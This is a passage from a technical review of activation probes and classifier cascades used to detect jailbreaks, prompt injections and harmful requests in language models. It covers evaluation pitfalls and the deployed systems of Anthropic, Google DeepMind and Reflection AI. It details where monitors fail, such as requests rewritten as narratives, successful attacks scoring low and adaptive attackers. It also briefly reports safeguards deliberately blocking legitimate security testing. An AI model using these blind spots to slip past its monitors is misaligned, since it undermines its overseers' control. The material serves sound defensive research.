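In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well their detector ranks prompts separately from how well its threshold classifies them. The detector inserts a few learned tokens near the start of the prompt and measures how strongly the model attends to them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.985 on familiar prompts to 0.850 on WildJailbreak. At the original threshold, the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Choosing a new threshold with labelled WildJailbreak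 prompts raised it only to 0.664. Part of the fall in F1 comes from the different share of harmful prompts in the two datasets, which affects F1 but not AUC.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) also found that thresholds did not carry over to a new dataset. Tsatsos trained probes for four models on XSTest and set each threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, another benchmark for over-refusal. The probes were also weak at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, so new thresholds could have fixed only part of the problem.

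### Holding out one dataset at a time

A probe that learns from many datasets should depend less on the quirks of any one of them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or other material that the model processes for a user.

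In ordinary cross-validation, researchers randomly split the prompts into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat for each part. Every dataset therefore appears in both the training and the test data. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, repeated for each dataset.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, each dataset held out |
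|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation thus overstated the AUC by about 0.08 to 0.17. This gap is much smaller than the drop Wang and colleagues found, plausibly because Fomin's training data was more varied. When Fomin held out AdvBench, the Llama 3.1 8B probe caught 91% of its requests at a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model, which also read the last layer, caught 15% or 42% of that dataset.

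The results varied a lot between datasets. The Llama probe caught 43% of HarmBench and 79% of the malicious prompts in WildJailbreak, and it wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary business emails from Enron. Reading the end of the chat template instead of the end of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of email injections. No layer or token position was best for every dataset.

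The best threshold varied too, from 0.01 to 0.73, so some of the gap in AUC may come from shifts in scores between probes. Fomin pools the scores from all the held-out datasets before calculating the AUC, but each dataset's scores come from a different probe. If one probe gives unusually low scores, the malicious prompts it scores can rank below benign prompts from another dataset, even if each probe ranks its own dataset well.

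Fomin also looked for dataset shortcuts, features that predict the label only because of which datasets are in the training data. Such shortcuts are easy to learn here. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were all malicious or all benign, so for those 11, recognising the dataset was enough to predict the label. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from its SAE features 96.6% of the time.

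To find shortcuts, Fomin measured how much of a feature's weight in the probe survives when one dataset is missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. If the weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out, $r_j$ is at most 0.1. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if $r_j$ was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted SAE features in each model, 14 were shortcuts in Llama and 22 in Gemma.

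Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe changed its average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. In another test, removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered the probe's accuracy on held-out data by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset thus seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, which would make it hard to remove dataset information without also losing some that is useful for detection. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

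### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

Since the models could recognise harmful prompts when asked, a probe might do better if it read their activations just after they were asked whether a prompt was harmful. Tillman and Mossing tried this with GPT-4o in 2025 and called it prompted probing. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, Elad David and Max Fomin studied which part of the question helps. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, and again held out each dataset in turn.

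They follow the user's message with a short instruction to start the response with "Input is" and a class, either malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the instruction. The software then discards the instruction and lets the model answer the original message, so the probe does not change the reply. This adds little computation because the instruction is only 29 tokens long and the model does not have to process the user's message again.

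David and Fomin compared this instruction with several alternatives. One asks for the same kind of answer but calls the classes A and B without explaining the letters. Another only tells the model to read the message carefully. The table shows how each changed the results compared with no added text, averaged over the datasets with malicious prompts.

| Added instruction | Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
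|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | AUC, points | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | AUC, points | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | AUC, points | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Read carefully | Caught at 1% false positives, percentage points | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | Caught at 1% false positives, percentage points | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | Caught at 1% false positives, percentage points | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

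The meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones for ranking, so the AUC improvement can't depend on words such as "malicious" in the instruction. It also probably doesn't come from the model computing the correct answer, since neither A nor B is correct. Something about preparing to classify the message seems to make malicious and benign prompts easier to separate.

The real labels did help at a false positive rate of 1%. In Llama, they raised the average share of malicious prompts caught from 31% to 51%, while the meaningless labels lowered it. An operator who wants few false alarms is therefore better off naming the real classes, at least for Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin caution that results at this threshold are noisy, but the real labels beat the meaningless ones on all nine datasets in both models.

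Gemma's activations offer a partial explanation. Without added text, the difference between malicious and benign activations pointed in a different direction for each source of attacks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With a classification instruction, the similarity rose to 0.90, so a direction learned from some sources worked better on the others. But any added text, even an unrelated fact about the ocean, produced most of this improvement on the other sources. So the closer alignment between sources can't fully explain why prompts are ranked better with classification instructions than with other text.

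The probe could have ranked prompts better by detecting either harmfulness or the style of an attack more clearly, since the benign prompts were mostly ordinary questions and instructions. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures real harm. They suggest testing the same instructions on an unrelated property, such as the type of task. If A and B helped there too, asking for a classification would seem to make prompts easier to sort in general. If not, the model may treat any request to classify as a question about safety.

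### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to hold out whole families of attacks, because training on a similar dataset can make an unfamiliar one easier to classify. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain direct harmful requests. Accuracy on them was 71% when Fomin held out one at a time, but 45% when both were held out. For two sets of jailbreaks, accuracy was only one percentage point lower when both were held out than when one was.

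Training on a new attack can also weaken a detector against other attacks. The detector that missed nearly all the suffix attacks on Llama 3 compares each prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples. Tehabsim and colleagues, who tested it at a false positive rate of 5%, replaced some of these examples with attacks similar to the ones it had missed. It then caught 100% of the suffix attacks, but its average detection rate for the other 11 attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of both the suffix attacks and the other families.

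The test also needs to record which attacks succeed. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates, and 27 of them worked on Llama. Their harmfulness score had an AUC of only 0.22 for predicting success, so successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones. With the threshold set for about 5% false positives, the detector blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. A classifier they trained to predict success had an AUC of 0.875 on a family of templates left out of its training. The templates all used the same set of requests, so this test is easier than one on a new kind of attack.

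Harmless test prompts should include some that closely resemble the harmful ones. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used 450 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. For example, a request to deploy malware can share much of its vocabulary with a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca. The probes separated new AdvBench requests from harmless XSTest prompts with AUCs above 0.99, but their AUCs on the main set of 70 pairs were 0.70 to 0.86.

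At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. With thresholds chosen on other pairs, the average error rate was still 23% to 33%. The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so the scores contained some information about what the user wanted. But scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold could reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

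Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed this problem. Wang and colleagues found false positive rates of 40% to 80% on the same benchmark. The two studies used probes at different layers and token positions and set their thresholds differently, so a false positive rate on XSTest applies only to the probe tested.

Comparing the probes with a text-only classifier trained on the same data can show whether the activations add anything. On XSTest, Tsatsos found AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes and 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier's AUC was 0.64, and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless.

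Text baselines can also expose flaws in the test. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, for example in Base64, their detector had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, while a simple measure of character variety scored at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts as well, the detector did no better than chance, because it had been detecting the encoding rather than the harm.

Even carefully matched pairs can contain textual clues. When Schwarz trained probes on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the AUC rose to at least 0.98. But a word-counting classifier trained the same way reached 0.955. The language models that wrote the pairs may have worded harmful and legitimate requests differently.

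Finally, researchers should report how many attacks a detector catches at a low false positive rate, with the threshold set on realistic harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe on four models. When they set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from the Dolly dataset, it flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. They then set a new threshold on the real users' prompts, aiming to flag only 1% of them. The probe's average AUC across the 12 attack families was 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the model, but at this threshold it caught an average of only 19% to 42% of the attacks.

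## How well do activation probes work in deployed systems?

Developers train the probes in deployed systems to detect harmful content rather than the jailbroken state itself. Probes do this with little compute, and the best published results come from systems that pair a probe with a language model. Probes still miss many harmful requests rewritten to look like something else.

### Anthropic's probe

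Anthropic's original classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025) judged the prompt and the reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless until one knows what the user asked. The new classifier was harder to get past but used 50% more compute, so the researchers turned to probes to reduce it. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al.), had found that a linear probe could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

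The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It joins the activations from every layer into one long vector $\boldsymbol{\psi}_t$ for each token $t$ and computes a raw score, $z_t = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}_t + b$. During training, it averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

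Averaging stops a single odd token from causing an alarm. If one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is −1.25, which is still on the harmless side of zero. The deployed software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The training labels were harder to handle. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before it has seen the rest. Suppose two exchanges open with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one goes on to ask about weapons. An ordinary loss function would tell the probe that the opening is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would settle on a probability of about 0.5 for both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

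$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the exchange's label, BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and the temperature $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores.

If a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points, the last point gets 99.8% of the weight, and the loss is about 0.06. With equal weights, the loss would be about 2.7, and training would push up the scores on the harmless opening. A harmless exchange with the same three scores would have a loss of about 3, because nearly all the weight would fall on the last point, where the high score is an error. Training therefore penalizes low scores before harm appears only slightly, but penalizes a confident false alarm heavily. This suits streaming,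 where one alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model, none of whom had contributed training data. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and more succeeded when the probe read fewer layers or when the researchers removed the averaging or the weighted loss. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, even after the model had produced some of the harmful text.

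### Sending suspicious exchanges to a classifier

A cascade runs a cheap detector on all traffic and a more expensive one on the exchanges that the first flags as suspicious. Anthropic first built one from two language models, the smaller costing about a third as much to run as the larger. The smaller model checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. If the larger model costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs an average of $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units. The smaller model accounts for 77% of that, so replacing it with a probe removes most of the cost.

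In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. An attack that scores 3 on the probe and −2 on the classifier has a final score of 0.75, so the system refuses it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. A harmless question that scores 1 on the probe and −4 on the classifier has a final score of −1.25, so the system answers it despite the probe's false alarm.

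Combining the two detectors helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ranked the attacks by each detector's score and found that the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two language-model classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. All the detectors were trained on the same exchanges, so differences in training data cannot explain this. A likelier explanation is that the classifier processes the text itself, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal activations. Wording that confuses one model may not confuse the other in the same way. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

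A probe combined with the small classifier let through fewer of the recorded attacks than a pair of language-model classifiers did. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, though equal weights did nearly as well. The small classifier can't catch every attack the probe misses, because it isn't run on exchanges that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

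### Refusals and break-ins

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

They also paid people to attack it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a method that worked on all eight questions.

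| System | Cost, with the older design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is a reduction in computation. The evidence for fewer refusals is less clear. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the two systems in the middle of the table, which don't use probes, refused even less often. The figures also come from different periods, and the systems were guarding different models.

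The evidence for better security is weaker than it appears from the rates. At the rate found for the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not a clear improvement. At the oldest design's rate, the average would be 3.7, and attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Paid attackers are also not the most capable. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the same cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

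### Finding a few harmful tokens in a very long prompt

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes for cyber misuse. They read activations from one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only over the user's input. They are therefore further from detecting a jailbroken state than Anthropic's probes, because they can't detect when the model starts to comply in its reply.

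The main problem was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Whether a probe can do this depends on how it combines its readings of many tokens into one score.

The simplest probe takes the mean over all $n$ tokens:

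$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j.$$

An attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network, giving $\mathbf{y}_j$, and learns which tokens deserve more weight. With $a_j = \exp(\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j)$ as the weight and $v_j = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j$ as the token's score, it computes

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j}.$$

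The rolling-window probe computes the same weighted average inside every run of $w = 10$ tokens and keeps the highest:

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j}.$$

These are the formulas for one attention head. The actual probes combine several, each with its own $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{v}$.

Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the attention probe gives the harmful tokens 20 times as much weight as the others. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the mean is 2, the attention score is 4.7 and the rolling score is 5. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the rolling score is still 5, but the mean and the attention score both fall to about −1 because there are enough harmless tokens to outweigh the request, even when each has a small weight.

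The real probes behaved much like this. The first five rows of the table show the share of harmful prompts missed, and the last four show the share of harmless prompts flagged. The last column shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompt.

| Test prompts | Mean | Attention | Rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
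| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as narratives, missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Short coding prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
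| Short security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns, flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

Taking a maximum can produce more false positives on longer prompts, because they contain more windows in which something might look harmful by accident. One variant kept the linear probe but replaced its mean with the highest value of a running average. It missed only 1.7% of the attacks in very long prompts, but flagged 13.6% of the very long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless security conversations.

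The miss rates also depend on how the researchers chose the threshold. They counted false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all of Gemini's users are harmless.

### Rewritten requests and adaptive attackers

The rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of narratives. For the known jailbreaks, the researchers applied a list of published methods to harmful requests, so the 2.4% covers jailbreak attempts, whether or not they would have worked. For the narratives, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as a natural part of a longer text. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so an automated grader checked that the reply was actually harmful. The narrative figure is therefore the better guide to how often the probe misses attacks that succeed.

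Language models also missed many of the narratives, so the difficulty is not specific to activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%, half as many as the probe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.9%.

None of these tests involved an attacker who studies the detector and adapts to it. The paper states that its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and it cites other work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible. It recommends combining probes with other measures, including ones that act on users' accounts. Google has deployed probes with Gemini based on these findings, but the error rates in the table come from prepared test sets, not live use.

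Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind got better results from a cascade. Its probe decides alone when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and a language model decides the cases in between. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In Anthropic's design, the probe cannot refuse anything without the classifier, which protects harmless users from the probe's most confident mistakes.

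### A probe that follows a whole session

Coding agents work through sessions of many messages and tool calls, and a harmful step can be buried among hundreds of ordinary ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for this setting. The probe keeps a memory of 128 numbers and updates it at every token, instead of averaging over a window, so its score can reflect something said much earlier. It has about 350,000 trainable values, compared with 501 billion in Beam, the model it monitors.

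Its training labels are more fine-grained than Anthropic's or Google's. A language model divided each session into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labeled each chunk separately. For comparison, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes with one label per session. They measured performance by AUC restricted to false positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. Probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.84 to 0.86 at identifying the harmful parts of the model's own output, while those trained on session labels scored 0.61 to 0.62. The probes trained on session labels were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm. A probe that is good at flagging harmful sessions may therefore be poor at identifying when to intervene.

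With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. With the threshold set to flag 1%, the probe's detection rate fell to 65.0%. Language models did better at low false positive rates when tested on isolated requests, which suggests that the probe's advantage comes partly from its training on long sessions.

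The most relevant test for jailbreaks used recorded attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Beam's own safeguards had let 8.27% of the attacker's attempts succeed. Only 0.56% of attempts both succeeded and went undetected by the probe, mostly because the probe raised an alarm before the answer began. But for 16 of the attacker's 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had also never faced the probe, so the test did not measure how well the probe detects an attacker that adapts to it.

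Alarms can also come late or not at all. Of 2,828 harmful test sessions, 795 had their first alarm after the first harmful chunk, and 168 had no alarm. An operator who wants to prevent a destructive command needs the alarm before the command runs.

### What a probe costs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the cost of a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per number:

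$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}.$$

A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. Even if the monitored model had twice as many layers, each twice as wide, the classifier would still need over 5,000 times as many.

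In a cascade, the classifier does nearly all the computation. The probe uses 377,000 operations per token and the classifier uses 8 billion, so if the probe passes on 5.5% of the traffic, the average is about 440 million operations per token. The probe accounts for less than a thousandth of that. Halving the number of exchanges it passes on would reduce computation far more than simplifying the probe could.

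Counting operations leaves out the work of moving activations and holding back text until the probe has scored it. Reflection AI measured this with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the four graphics processors that ran Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but adding a fifth processor for every four is expensive unless it can also do other work.

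This extra computing is still small compared with that of some other monitoring. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. The two are not directly comparable, because *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes probes as only the bottom layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring, beneath a language-model reviewer and an investigating agent, and the monitoring aims to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves.

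### When almost everyone is harmless

Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are attacks, and a detector catches 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless exchanges, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and the share of correct alarms rises to $95/595 \approx 16\%$. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would raise that share only to 17%. When attacks are this rare, lowering the false positive rate improves the share of correct alarms much more than catching the last few attacks does.

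A cascade can therefore use a probe that flags too many exchanges to be used alone. Anthropic's probe passes on about 55,000 exchanges in every million. If a million exchanges include 100 attacks and the probe passes on 98 of them, fewer than one in 500 of the flagged exchanges is an attack. Refusing all the flagged exchanges would drive users away, but sending them to a classifier only takes more computation. If the combined score then catches 97% of those 98 attacks, the system catches about 95. Attacks missed at the two stages add up, so the probe's threshold has to be low enough to send nearly every attack to the classifier.

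If 16% of alarms are correct, that may be enough to justify ending a reply but far too few to justify closing an account. The share of correct alarms can't be calculated from Anthropic's results, because the 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic refused, including any real attacks, and nobody knows exactly how many attacks there were.

Even a low false-alarm rate per exchange can add up over a long session. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless session of 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one. Reflection AI therefore set its thresholds by the share of harmless sessions interrupted. Even so, the rate varied widely with the users. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding work, but 6.9% of harmless sessions in data from deployment. If one session in 10,000 were harmful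 and the probe caught 94% of those, about one alarm in 60 would be correct at the first rate, and about one in 740 at the second.

Some operators deliberately accept more false alarms. SC Media reports that the safeguards against cyber misuse in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, first screen the model's activations and then use a classifier to decide. Anthropic says it gave these safeguards a wider "safety margin" than those in earlier models, and that they block many harmless requests as a result. A security professional testing a client's network with permission may send the same request as a criminal, and the operator can't tell from the text or the activations who has permission. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

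## Does a probe's reading show what the model is using?

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about some property, but not that the model uses this information when it replies. An operator who only wants an alarm may not care about the difference, but it matters to anyone who takes a high score to mean that the model recognises a request as harmful, or that a jailbreak has disabled its refusals.

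### Information a model has no use for

The toy model's refusals depend only on the first two entries of its activation. If harmful prompts happened to have a higher third entry, a probe could detect them with perfect accuracy by reading that entry, even though changing it would never change a reply.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why a probe's reading may not show what the model is using. Researchers fit the probe, a separate classifier, to the activations of an already trained model without checking what the model does with those activations. The probe therefore shows only a correlation between the activations and the property it predicts.

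In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this information probably came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. In a related test with random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

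Language models also carry information that they fail to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined wrong answers from a model. In one setting, a probe on the final layer picked the right answer from about 50 candidates 74% of the time.

A probe can detect harmful prompts even in models without safety training. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) probed five base versions of Mamba, which carries information forward through a running state instead of attention. The probes' AUCs for harmful prompts ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

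A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Some activations in the middle layers affected the count even though probes could barely read the count from them. Probes could read the count from activations in the last layer, but the information there had no effect.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may score well because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by memorising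 which word has which label. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the MLP did nearly as well on the control task.

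Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend this control to properties of whole sentences. Whole prompts seldom recur as words do, so memorising random labels for some prompts would not help with new ones. Researchers have to find something else that repeats. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an activation's position in the model's written reasoning, and gives all activations at the same position the same random label. It also shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes' AUCs were higher than those of the shuffled controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their success.

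For jailbreak probes, the repeated element could be the attack template or the source dataset. A probe that can learn random labels for templates could also do well on the real labels by recognising templates. This is a serious risk, because Fomin could identify a prompt's dataset almost every time. High selectivity would reduce the worry about memorisation but would not show that the model uses the information.

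### Removing the information

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, as in directional ablation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it read, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

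| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unmodified | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could read both part of speech and phrase boundaries well, but only removing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions more than removing random directions did. This comparison is essential because removing so many directions does a lot of damage by itself. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so a null result applies only to the layer tested.

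Removal can also go too far or not far enough. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness $C$, how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity $S$, here meaning how well it preserves everything else. It combines them as

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability $R$ is zero. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has an $R$ of 0.45.

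Tests that remove harm directions have given conflicting results. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) ablated such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and the refusal rate fell from about 94% to about 60%. The models evidently used the direction, but they still refused most of the time without it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and their replies stayed safe even after the harm direction was completely removed. Removing a difference-in-means direction had about the same effect as a random intervention. This is evidence that the direction did not control refusal in those models, though other features could have taken over, as dormant features did in Prakash and colleagues' ablations.

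### Steering along the probe's direction

Researchers can also add a probe's direction to the activations and see whether the model behaves as if the property had changed. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) did this with probes that separate true statements from false ones. It asked Llama 2 models to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and measured the effect of steering as

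$$E = \frac{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}}.$$

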